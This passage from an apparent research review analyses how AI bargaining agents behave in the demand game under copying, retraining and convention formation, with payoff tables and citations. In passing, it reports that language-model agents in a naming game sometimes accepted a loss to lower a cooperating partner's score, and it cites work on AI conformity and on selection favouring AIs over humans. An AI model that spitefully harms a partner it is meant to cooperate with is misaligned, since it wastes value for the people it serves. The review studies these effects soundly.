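| Always demand 6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 6, 4 |
| Demand 5, but after the partner demands 6, demand 4 with 80 percent probability | 5, 5 | 3.2, 4.8 | 5, 5 |

The last rule gives a greedy partner something, but less than the 5 it could get by being fair. A developer can look for this combination with four tests:

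1. Pair the agent with itself. Train several runs, test each in both roles, and report every run separately. An average could hide failures like the two greedy runs in eight.

2. Pair it with separately trained agents. Include other runs of the same method and agents from other developers. Piche and colleagues paired agents only by matching run number, so their scores don't show whether two successful runs would cooperate with each other.

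3. Pair it with a greedy agent and record both payoffs. In the ten-unit game, a partner that always demands 6 should average less than 5, or greed pays. The agent must then concede in fewer than five rounds out of six, which limits its own average to less than 3.33. If the greedy partner never changes, this resistance is a pure loss compared with always conceding.

4. Freeze it and train a new learner against it. Use several runs and enough training, since a test of 100 steps would have missed the weakness in GPT-5 nano. If the learner ends up with 6, the agent is exploitable. If it ends up with 4, the agent is the greedy one, even though the learner found no way to exploit it.

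## Predicting what happens when agents are copied

An agent that does well in paired tests won't necessarily become common. When many agents bargain in one market, users tend to drop those that earn little and adopt copies of those that earn more. A demand that succeeds against today's agents may fail once many agents make it. Evolutionary game theorists study this feedback, though most of their work on the demand game was meant to explain human norms.

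### From reproduction to copying

Let $x_k$ be the fraction of agents that make demand $k$, let $u_k$ be what that demand earns on average, and let $\bar u$ be the average over all agents. The standard model is the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=x_k\,(u_k-\bar u)$$

This has the same form as the expected drift of a Roth–Erev learner, so a demand spreads only if it earns more than the average. But here each agent keeps its demand, and the share of agents making each demand changes.

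When the equation is applied to AI, copying replaces reproduction, so a demand's share grows when users adopt more agents that make it. Mutation stands for differences between versions, such as a new release that demands 5 where the old one demanded 4. Random matching stands for a shared market in which any agent may meet any other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly describes the intensity of selection as how quickly agents copy successful peers, or how quickly users discard agents and developers replace them. It also says that researchers still need to work out which evolutionary concepts carry over.

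Some researchers have already modelled copying among language model agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), 512 simulated users choose a model and a general instruction for it, and the less successful users imitate the more successful ones. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applied the replicator equation to three types of agent built on the model Kimi-K2, which played by submitting programs. The cooperative type did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while the payoff-maximising type took over in the Coin Game. Neither study used a demand game, and the second suggests that success in one game may not carry over to another.

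The translation has two weak points. A few developers decide which agents exist, so the population can change in large jumps. Users also choose agents for many reasons besides how well they bargain.

### Two stable populations

In the ten-unit game, demands of 4, 5 and 6 earn 4, $5(1-x_6)$ and $6x_4$ on average. The table gives these payoffs in four populations:

| Population | Demanding 4 earns | Demanding 5 earns | Demanding 6 earns |
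|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2/3 demand 4, 1/3 demand 6 | 4 | 3.33 | 4 |
| Equal thirds | 4 | 3.33 | 2 |
| 2/3 demand 4, 2/15 demand 5, 1/5 demand 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If everyone demands 5, a newcomer with any other demand earns less and dies out. A strategy that resists rare newcomers in this way is called evolutionarily stable.

The mixed population in the second row is stable too. If the share demanding 6 rises above a third, those agents meet each other more often and earn less than 4, so their share falls again. If it drops below a third, they earn more than 4 and their share grows. A newcomer demanding 5 earns only 3.33 because it gets nothing in the third of its meetings where the other agent demands 6. Everyone in the population averages 4, as in the wasteful convention between two players, so copying the most successful agent doesn't help.

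The last row is a tipping point, where all three demands earn the same but a small shift in either direction grows. If fewer than a fifth of agents demand 6 and fewer than two thirds demand 4, demanding 5 earns the most, and the population moves to all 5. If more than a fifth demand 6 and more than two thirds demand 4, the agents demanding 5 disappear. Populations outside these two regions can go either way. Starting from equal thirds, the population ends up all 5, as the pair of gradient learners did. Starting from 60 percent demanding 4, 10 percent demanding 5 and 30 percent demanding 6, it ends up a mix of 4s and 6s.

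These results follow from the replicator equation, which assumes an infinite population. Simulations suggest that they hold roughly in finite ones. In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) paired off individuals who demanded a third, a half or two thirds of a cake, and let each strategy reproduce according to how much cake it won. Most starting points led to everyone demanding half, but a substantial minority led to a population split evenly between those demanding a third and those demanding two thirds. The simulations closely matched earlier results by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who had solved the replicator equation for the same game.

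### When copies meet copies

So far, agents have met at random. Now suppose that a fraction $r$ of each agent's meetings are with agents that make the same demand, and the rest are random. This might happen if a company's agents bargain mostly with one another.

A demand of 4 still earns 4. A demand of 6 earns nothing from meetings with its own type, so it averages $6(1-r)x_4$. In a stable mixed population of 4s and 6s, both must earn the same, which gives

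$$6(1-r)\,x_4=4\quad\Rightarrow\quad x_4=\frac{2}{3(1-r)}$$

The share of 4s is now above two thirds, because collisions between copies have driven out some of the 6s. A rare newcomer demanding 5 earns 5 when it meets a copy of itself and 5 when it meets a 4:

$$u_5=5r+5(1-r)\,x_4=\frac{10}{3}+5r$$

This exceeds 4 when $r$ is above $2/15$, or about 13 percent. The tipping point in the table disappears at the same value. Above it, no mixture of all three demands stays constant, and any population with some agents demanding 5 ends up with all of them demanding 5.

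Two thirds of the newcomer's gain comes indirectly, through the fall in the number of 6s. If copies suddenly began to meet one another more often, the old mixture would still be in place at first. A newcomer would then earn only $10/3+5r/3$, so it would need an $r$ above 40 percent to earn more than 4 straight away. Someone who tests a fair agent before the mixture has adjusted could therefore wrongly conclude that it can't succeed.

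The same derivation works for other demands. If the choices are a share $L$, a half and $1-L$, the threshold is

$$r>2L-\frac{L}{1-L}$$

For demands of a third, a half and two thirds, this gives a threshold of 1/6. That fits the finding by D'Arms and colleagues that the mixed population virtually disappeared when the correlation, defined in the same way as $r$, was 0.2. The threshold is never above about 17 percent, whatever the value of $L$.

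Skyrms suggested that correlated encounters could be the beginning of an explanation of the human concept of justice, and later stressed that the claim was modest. D'Arms and colleagues doubted that positive correlation was a realistic assumption, and built their simulation so that strategies could also avoid their own kind. If agents demanding 6 can recognise and avoid one another, they collide less often, so more than a third of the population can demand 6 before their payoff falls to 4. Newcomers demanding 5 then meet more 6s and get less than 3.33.

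Copies can also meet often because they are near each other. In *Bargaining with neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) simulated players on a grid who bargained with their neighbours and imitated them. These populations almost always reached equal division, and quickly, whereas populations of strangers under the replicator equation reached it only sometimes. Players who copy their neighbours end up surrounded by others who make the same demand, which probably explains part of the difference, although the two models also use different rules for copying.

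It is unclear whether AI agents would reach the threshold. $r$ counts only meetings with the same type beyond those expected at random, so a large market share isn't enough. A new version with 1 percent of the market would need to meet its own type in about 14 percent of its deals. That seems plausible for agents that divide computing time inside one company, but much less so if one developer sells mainly to buyers and another mainly to sellers. The calculation also assumes that copies always make the same demand, but language models may not, because their answers can vary randomly.

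### Labels allow lasting inequality

In an unlabelled population, copying removes long-run differences in earnings. If one demand earns more than another, its share grows until the two earn the same or one disappears. The mixed population has many 6–4 splits, but an agent that gets 6 in one meeting may get nothing in the next because the other agent also demands 6, and both types average 4.

Visible labels change this because agents can base their demands on them. Suppose agents carry the label A or B, which could stand for a developer or a version number. Two agents with the same label each demand 5. When the labels differ, A demands 6 and B demands 4. No agent gains by deviating alone, because 5–5 and 6–4 are both equilibria. An unlabelled population can't follow this rule, because the two players have no way to determine who should demand 6. O'Connor (2025) calls such labels symmetry breakers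 in a lecture on the evolution of unfairness.

If a fraction $a$ of agents carry label A and all agents meet at random, the average payoffs are

$$u_A=5a+6(1-a)=6-a\qquad\quad u_B=4a+5(1-a)=5-a$$

An A agent always earns exactly 1 unit more, however large or small its group is. Nothing is wasted either.

Whether the inequality lasts depends on what users can copy. If B's users copy only other B agents, they all earn the same and have no reason to change. If they can switch to A, A's share of the agents grows until no B agents are left, and everyone then earns 5. If B agents can falsely present themselves as A, agents soon can't use the label to decide what to demand. An unequal convention between developers is therefore most likely to last where it is hard to fake labels and hard to switch developers.

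Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, showed in simulations that such conventions can arise by chance. Their agents could demand 30, 50 or 70 percent. The agents remembered recent partners' demands and usually chose the best reply to them, so they learned from experience rather than copying one another. In one run with two labelled groups of 50, after 225 periods the members of each group split equally with one another, but one group took 70 percent when bargaining with the other.

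The paper also proves that equal division is the most likely state in the very long run, both within and between groups, if memories are long, the population is much larger than the memory length and random choices are rare. But without labels, one wasteful population of aggressive and passive agents lasted more than a billion periods. With labels, moves from an unequal convention to equal division were so rare that Axtell and colleagues didn't try to measure how long they took, even for groups of ten.

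### A population that invents its demands

The calculations above allow only three demands. Freeborn adapted his model of learners that invent demands to describe a single population. There is one set of weights, and each demand's weight stands for the number of agents making it. Every turn, the simulation draws two demands at random according to their weights and plays them against each other. Reinforcement and invention work as they did for two learners.

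The number and length of the runs were also the same. The waste figures below come from the mean rewards:

| Method | Mean demand | Mean reward | Waste, one population | Waste, two learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 0.43 | 0.43 | 14% | 15% |
| Weighted forgetting | 0.45 | 0.45 | 10% | 6% |
| Even forgetting | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20% | 8% |
| Discounting, 1% a turn | 0.49 | 0.46 | 8% | 14% |

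Freeborn concludes that populations are fairer and more efficient overall than pairs of learners. The efficiency claim holds clearly only for discounting. With either weighted or even forgetting, populations wasted more of the resource than pairs did.

His evidence for fairness is that average rewards varied much less between runs in a population than with two learners. Without forgetting, their standard deviation was 0.05, compared with 0.13 for two learners. But the population figure uses the average over all members, while the two-learner figure compares individual players. Some agents in a population could earn much more than others and the average could still be the same in every run.

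The mean demands are better evidence. In a mixed population of 4s and 6s, the average demand is 4.67, but the average payoff is only 4 because 6s collide with each other. In Freeborn's populations, the average demand and average payoff were almost identical, except under discounting, so most of the populations can't have ended up in a mixture like this. Instead, they wasted resources by asking for too little. Freeborn explains that a demand for more than half the resource can never dominate a population, because the agents making it would keep colliding.

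A population that demands 0.43 isn't stable, because a newcomer demanding 0.5 earns more. But without forgetting, the better demand again spreads slowly. Its weight relative to the old demand doubles only when the run becomes about 70 times as long. No forgetting corresponds to never retiring an old agent. Developers do withdraw old versions, so the rows with forgetting may be a better guide, but the right rate of forgetting is unknown.

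### Fixed artificial agents among people who copy

*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models copying among people, who play the ultimatum game and imitate those who earn more. Each person has an offer $p$ and a minimum acceptable offer $q$. Without artificial agents, both $p$ and $q$ fall to zero.

The artificial agents never change their strategy. As responders, they accept a higher offer with a higher probability $f(p)$. As proposers, they guess each person's minimum and offer that amount, which rewards people for insisting on more. The main simulations had 100 people, and artificial agents made up a tenth of their encounters. The people could end up in three different states:

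- Successful nudging. People's offers and minimums settle at a fairer level set by the artificial agents.
- Failed nudging. Both fall to zero, as they do without artificial agents.
- Unintended consequences. People make offers that the artificial agents accept, but their own minimums are so high that they reject all offers from other people.

The first state requires a level $p$ at which

$$(1-p)\,f'(p)=f(p)+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

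where $\gamma$ is the fraction of encounters with artificial agents. Raising an offer costs the proposer money in every successful deal, including all those with other people, and only the artificial agents reward it. When they are rare, their reward has to be very sharp. If $\gamma$ is a tenth and the agents accept an offer of 25 percent half the time, their acceptance rate must rise from 10 to 90 percent over a range of about 9 percent of the resource. "Fair" offers are then still only a little above a quarter, because that is where the agents draw the line. When Cimpeanu and Stewart moved the line to half, the third state disappeared and people could reach an equal split.

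The equilibria are analytic results, and simulations matched them. However, the analysis considers only small changes in strategy, so the third state may be less secure than it looks. A person who lowered their minimum in one step to what other people offer would earn slightly less from the artificial agents but start earning from those people.

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) reports that when copying depended strongly on payoffs, AI responders that insisted on fair offers made the population fairer, while AI proposers alone had no effect. A responder can make an unfair offer fail, but a generous proposer does nothing to stop greedy players. In the demand game, an agent that always demands 5 both causes demands of 6 to fail and leaves enough for another player to get 5.

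### When a few developers decide

A developer with a large market share can act like these fixed agents. In the mixed population of 4s and 6s, suppose one developer makes all its agents demand 5, whatever they earn. If it controls more than $2/15$ of the market, the share of 6s eventually falls below a fifth, and demanding 5 becomes the best choice for everyone else. The developer has to be patient, because with 15 percent of the market, its agents would earn about 3.6 at first while the 4s still earned 4. Copying by payoff alone would eliminate the 5s before they had any effect.

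A developer can also damage an equal convention. If it controls more than a fifth of the market and its agents insist on 6, agents that demand 5 average less than 4, so they switch to demanding 4. The developer doesn't gain from this, though it might do it by mistake. Its agents earn nothing at first and always average less than 4.8 afterwards, compared with 5 under the equal convention. But if its agents are labelled, others can learn to concede only to them, and then insisting on 6 can benefit the developer.

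Users' other reasons for choosing an agent can have a similar effect. Suppose that agents demanding 6 come from a model that is also better at other work, and that users value this as much as 1 extra unit per round. The mixture is then stable when $6x_4+1=4$, so half of the agents demand 6 and the waste rises from 20 to 30 percent. Users also may not know which agents earn the most. According to the review by Zheng and colleagues, people in recent experiments often responded to what others did and not to what they earned.

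How much developers can control is part of a wider dispute. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that competition will shape which AI traits get copied, and that the result is likely to endanger people. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine* examines the limits of the analogy with natural selection. Boudry's later post, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that selection doesn't by itself make AI selfish, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He compares this to the difference between domesticated and feral animals.

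The demand game supports part of each view. Copying agents by payoff can keep a population in a wasteful mixture of demands that nobody chose, and a breeder with enough of the market can move the population to equal shares. But a breeder that selects the highest earners applies the same selection pressure as the market. To move the population out of the mixture, the breeder has to keep agents that demand 5 while they still earn less than the rest.

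## Predicting what happens when agents are retrained on each other

Copying can only spread demands that some agent already makes. A developer that retrains its agents can also produce a demand that no agent in the market has tried, because training searches for the demand that would have earned the most. This makes retraining faster and less stable than copying.

In the simplest model, each developer logs the demands its agents faced and trains the next version to earn as much as possible against that log. The new generation therefore plays the best reply to the old one. This training assumes that partners will keep behaving as before, which is false if other developers are retraining too.

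### Retraining everyone at once

Suppose every agent in the ten-unit game demands 4. Every partner in the logs then leaves 6 units, so training on those logs produces agents that demand 6. Once all developers have released these agents, each pair demands 12 units in total and earns nothing. The next logs contain only demands of 6, to which the best reply is 4, so the following generation demands 4 again. The cycle continues because each generation is trained to respond to the previous one but plays against its own. Agents average 2 units per game, compared with 5 if they had split equally.

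A market that starts with a third of agents demanding 4, a third demanding 5 and a third demanding 6 falls into the same cycle. Demanding 4 earns the most against that mixture, so the next generation demands 4, and the one after that demands 6. If everyone starts by demanding 5, the best reply is also 5, so demands don't change.

An agent one generation behind does well in this cycle because it demands 4 when the others demand 6, and 6 when they demand 4. It averages 5, while the others average 2. A developer that noticed the pattern could gain by copying the previous generation's demand instead of replying to it.

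*Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining* (Khan, 2018) studies competition between learning rules. Each agent sees a sample of last period's demands. If every demand in the sample is the same share $x$, the agent must demand either $x$, as an imitator would, or $1-x$, the best reply. These are the same only when $x$ is one half. Khan proves that everyone demanding half is the only neutrally stable state, meaning that no newcomer with a different rule can earn more than the rules already there. The proof doesn't show that a market will reach that state, because Khan doesn't model how rules are selected.

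### Retraining a quarter at a time

Developers rarely release on the same day. Suppose that at each step they retrain a random quarter of all agents on the current market, starting from everyone demanding 4. Demanding 4 always earns 4, so the best reply depends on whether demanding 6 earns more than that:

| Step | Share demanding 6 before | Demanding 6 would earn | Retrained agents demand | Share demanding 6 after |
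|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6.00 | 6 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 4.50 | 6 | 43.8% |
| 3 | 43.8% | 3.38 | 4 | 32.8% |
| 4 | 32.8% | 4.03 | 6 | 49.6% |

The share demanding 6 overshoots one third, falls back and overshoots again. It never settles, but it stays between 25 and 50 percent. If developers retrain a fraction $f$ of agents at each step, the share ends up moving between

$$\frac13-\frac f3\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac13+\frac{2f}3$$

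When a tenth of the agents are retrained at a time, this range is 30 to 40 percent. Smaller steps therefore make the cycle smaller and bring the market close to the stable mixture of 4s and 6s that copying can also produce.

Staggering the releases recovers most of the lost earnings. Releasing a quarter of the agents at a time raises their long-run average to about 3.9 units, nearly twice what they earn in the synchronized cycle but slightly less than the 4 units that every agent could secure by always demanding 4.

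### Why nobody goes back to demanding 5

If all partners demand either 4 or 6, demands of 5 and 6 both succeed only against the 4s, but 6 earns one more unit each time. Training therefore never selects 5, however low the average payoff falls. Axtell and colleagues, whose agents could demand 30, 50 or 70 percent, likewise note that demanding 50 percent is never the best reply for an agent whose partners have never demanded 50 percent.

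Demanding an equal share, 5, can be certain to die out while some agents still do it. Demanding 5 earns more than demanding 6 only if more than one agent demands 5 for every five that demand 4. Below that threshold, retraining a random group of agents to demand 6 leaves this ratio unchanged, because it removes 4s and 5s in the same proportion, and retraining them to demand 4 lowers it. For example, suppose equal numbers of agents demand 4, 5 and 6, and developers retrain 80 percent of them at once. Then 87 percent demand 4 and 7 percent demand 5, which is too few for 5 to be the best reply, so the share demanding 5 keeps shrinking.

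A developer could reverse this by deliberately releasing agents that demand 5. If everyone demands 4 and the developer switches more than a sixth of the market to 5, the best reply becomes 5 and the whole market moves to equal shares at the next retraining. The developer would have to do this knowing that 6 was the best reply to the demands in its own logs.

### Logs, release dates and random variation

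The starting point and the retraining schedule both affect the outcome. The table shows what happens when agents always make the best reply to their logs:

| Retraining schedule | Starting with everyone at 4 | Starting with equal thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once, using the last generation's log | Alternates 4 and 6; average pay 2 | Falls into the same cycle |
| Everyone at once, using the last two generations' logs | Repeats 4, 4, 6; average pay 2.67 | Everyone demands 5 |
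| A random quarter at a time | 25 to 50% demand 6; average pay 3.9 | Everyone demands 5 |
| Four groups in a fixed order | 25 or 50% demand 6; average pay 3.75 | Everyone demands 5 |

Longer logs and staggered releases can move the market that starts with equal thirds toward demands of 5, because they keep some 5s in the data while the share of 6s falls. If a quarter of the agents are retrained at each step, 62.5 percent demand 4 after two steps, and the rest divide evenly between 5 and 6. Demanding 5 then earns 4.06, more than demanding 4 or 6. Neither change helps a market that starts with no 5s.

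Retraining on a longer log also works less well than staggering releases. *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* (2020) proposes giving recent play more weight than older play, partly to prevent unwanted cycles. Suppose developers retrain all agents at once on a log in which the latest generation counts for a quarter and everything earlier for three quarters. The share of 6s in the log then follows exactly the path in the four-step table, and the overall proportion of 4s and 6s is about right. But all agents of one generation make the same demand, so an agent demanding 4 never meets one demanding 6, and agents average only 2.5 units, compared with 3.9 when the releases are staggered.

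With very short memories, cycles can appear even between two players who choose independently. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions with Applications to Multiagent Learning* (2012) computes the long-run behaviour of learners that reply to a short record of past moves and occasionally make mistakes. In one game, a couple choose between the ballet and a football match. When the record holds each player's last two moves, the learners spend a third of their time in each of the two conventions and a third in a cycle.

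Random variation between versions could lead agents to demand 5 again, but in the synchronized market it has to be large. Suppose a fraction $\mu$ of newly trained agents choose a demand at random while the rest make the best reply, which is 4. The next generation's best reply is 5 only if $\mu$ is between 43 and 60 percent. Below that range too few agents demand 5, and above it too many demand 6. The same range applies if agents explore at rate $\mu$ while in use. Developers would need this much randomness only once, because a market at 5 stays there when they reduce the randomness.

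Smaller amounts of variation can help or hurt, depending on how agents learn. Freeborn, summarising earlier simulations, reports that small mutation rates almost guarantee the equal split when agents imitate their most successful neighbours, but can prevent coordination when agents make best replies.

*Lattice Dynamics of Inequity* (Weisbuch, 2018) describes agents that learn only from the payoffs of demands they have tried. Each agent keeps a score $J_k$ for each demand $k$, which shrinks by a fraction $\gamma$ per game and grows by whatever the demand earns. The agent chooses demand $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta J_k}$, so a higher $\beta$ means less exploration. If $\beta/\gamma$ is below about 4, agents never develop lasting preferences. Above that, they can all settle on demanding 50 percent, all settle on demanding 30 percent, or divide into some that demand 70 percent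 and others that demand 30 percent. The starting scores influence which of these happens.

The outcome in which everyone demands 30 percent can't last under best replies, because a demand of 70 percent would always succeed. Weisbuch's agents can miss this because they rarely demand that much. The same could happen in AI training. A developer can discover that a demand of 6 would succeed against 4 by playing new versions against simulated partners, but not by only reinforcing the most rewarded behaviour in its logs if every logged agent demanded 4. The cycle therefore depends on training that evaluates demands nobody has made, and a more limited method could leave a market stuck at 4.

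### Adaptive play with mistakes

In Young's (1993) model of adaptive play, which Khan summarises, agents usually make the best reply to a random sample of past demands but occasionally make a mistake. Over a very long horizon, a population of identical agents spends most of its time at or near the equal split. The time this takes matters because a market may need many thousands of rounds of learning to get there, while a developer might retrain its agents only a few times a year.

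Axtell and colleagues estimated this waiting time for ten agents that chose at random 10 percent of the time. Starting from a mixture of aggressive and passive agents, a population with a memory of 13 past opponents took more than 100,000 periods on average to reach equal division. With a memory of 18, it took around a million. The time grew exponentially with both memory and population size, so although longer logs help a market that already has some 5s, they could keep a market with none from reaching equal division for a very long time.

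If each period stood for a monthly release, 100,000 periods would take more than 8,000 years. At one deal per second, agents that keep learning while in use could get through 100,000 periods in little more than a day, although a larger population would need far more.

The long-run prediction holds for more than one kind of mistake. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2017), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, study agents who make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff. They prove that the long-run convention in the demand game is the Nash bargaining solution, which is the equal split when the players are identical. If agents deviate intentionally, the long-run convention is more egalitarian than Nash's solution. This difference matters only when the players' positions differ, for example because they value the units differently.

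### Conventions in groups of language models

Language models can establish conventions without retraining, by reacting to a short record of recent meetings. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), later published in *Science Advances* (2025). In each step, two randomly chosen agents simultaneously pick a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't.

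The standard groups had 24 agents, each with ten possible names to choose from and a memory of five meetings. The prompt didn't mention that agents belonged to a group. All agents in a group ran on the same model, either one of three Llama models with 70 billion parameters or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old. Every model established group-wide conventions, and three of the four did so within 15 rounds across the population. Groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed.

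The groups favoured some names even when single agents showed no preference. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in Llama-3.1-70B with only two names, Q and M. On its first choice, the model picked M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. It almost always kept its name after a match and switched after a mismatch. But it responded differently to mirror-image histories. After failing with M and then Q, it chose M 85 percent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. By the third meeting, 56 percent of choices were M, and the bias grew from there.

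A similar bias could affect a bargaining market without showing up in a test of first demands. Models might open with 4 and 6 equally often but respond more strongly to a collision than to unclaimed units. Their demands would then drift down over repeated meetings.

Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other name. In a group of 48 Llama-3-70B agents, one such agent, or 2 percent of the group, was enough to overturn the weaker of the two conventions. With Llama-2-70B, it could take 67 percent. In Llama-3.1-70B groups, the weaker convention collapsed without any such agents.

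Newer results vary in the same way. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares models with people, and reports that groups of people switch conventions when 25 percent of members are committed to the alternative. Two models switched at 20 percent, five needed 30 percent or more, two didn't switch at any share tested, and two never formed a convention. A developer therefore can't assume that a tipping point found in one model, or in people, applies to another model.

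Large groups offer little protection against agents conforming to a bad majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how the current balance of opinion affects an agent's choice in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini followed the majority just as strongly or slightly more so, while their own bias toward one option tended to weaken. In a demand game, following the majority would strengthen a convention of demanding 5, but it would cause more collisions if most agents demanded 6.

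### What naming games leave out

In naming games, both agents always receive identical payoffs and no name is worth more than another, so the agents have no conflict of interest. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses the same design. Such experiments can measure whether a group reaches agreement, how quickly, and how easily a minority can change it, but not whether an agent would accept 4 so that its partner could have 6.

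A naming convention also requires both agents to do the same thing, whereas a 6–4 split requires them to make different demands. A committed minority in a naming game therefore gets others to adopt its name, but in a market where everyone else demands 5, a minority that insists on 6 gives the others a reason to lower their demand to 4 rather than raise it to 6.

The habits that produce agreement on names could produce waste in a demand game. Llama-3.1 kept a name that had just succeeded and switched after a failure. Suppose agents treat demands the same way and can demand only 4 or 6 of 10 units. A demand of 4 always succeeds, so agents demanding 4 never change. When two agents both demand 6, they fail and switch to 4. Eventually at most one agent still demands 6, and nearly every pair leaves 2 units unclaimed. A model that compared the sizes of its payoffs might avoid this, but a naming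 game doesn't test that ability because every match gives the same payoff.

Ashery and colleagues report that their agents often treated the partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to reduce the partner's score, even though the two scores rose and fell together. Such agents might behave worse when their interests conflict.

### Selection and repeated training

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) studies language models under repeated selection, though not in a bargaining game. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, and each new agent's prompt was a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Agents received no feedback and didn't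 know how the market paid them.

Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in a market that fined wrong answers. It fell from 37 to 10 percent in a market that did not fine wrong answers but charged agents for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. Selecting for cheaper or faster negotiators could similarly change what they demand, without anyone intending it.

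The experiment also shows that selection can quickly remove variety. In eight of the ten runs that penalized token use, all the final agents descended from a single founder. If the few agents that demand 5 disappear in this way, best replies to the remaining demands of 4 and 6 won't bring them back.

A third condition replaced agents at random, without selection. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent. The change wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting prompts may alter behaviour by itself. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) lacked this control. In that study, agents spent ten generations playing a donor game, in which one player can give up resources to benefit another. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents, but some of this could have come from how each model wrote new strategies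 rather than from selection. A study of bargaining agents would need the same control, because a model asked to rewrite a negotiator's prompt might make the negotiator fairer or tougher regardless of which strategies had earned more.

Researchers have also trained language models repeatedly on negotiation, but mostly to improve one agent. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) retrained models over four rounds of deployment in six negotiation games. Average returns rose on held-out versions of all six games, and agreement rates exceeded 95 percent after the first round in two of them. As a safeguard, the paper suggests keeping the best policy so far instead of automatically using the latest one. That wouldn't stop the cycle between demands of 4 and 6, because the agent that demands 6 does score best until everyone else releases one too.

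*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) trains Qwen3 models against a fixed GPT-4.1 opponent instead of one that adapts to them, partly to prevent the models from collapsing into a narrow range of behaviour. A fixed opponent makes training steadier for one developer, but if several developers use the same one, their agents could end up making the same demands. If that opponent demands 4, they will all release agents that demand 6.

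Something like the overshoot appears within a single training run. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a Qwen3 buyer learned to open with lower and lower prices during the first 12 iterations. Between iterations 12 and 20, its opening offers were the lowest of the run and it closed the fewest deals. It later learned to keep sellers engaged with persuasion, which silent players in a demand game can't do. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) includes a negotiation game in which models train by self-play, so the partner changes along with the learner, but the players can talk and exchange several kinds of resources.

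Experiments on language models have tested whether groups form conventions, whether committed minorities can overturn them and whether selection changes a population's behaviour, but none of these experiments used a demand game. No one seems to have published a study in which several developers' bargaining models, or stand-ins for them, retrain on one another's logged demands over many generations. The synchronized cycle, the damping from staggered releases and the permanent loss of demands for 5 are still predictions from arithmetic and simulations of much simpler agents.
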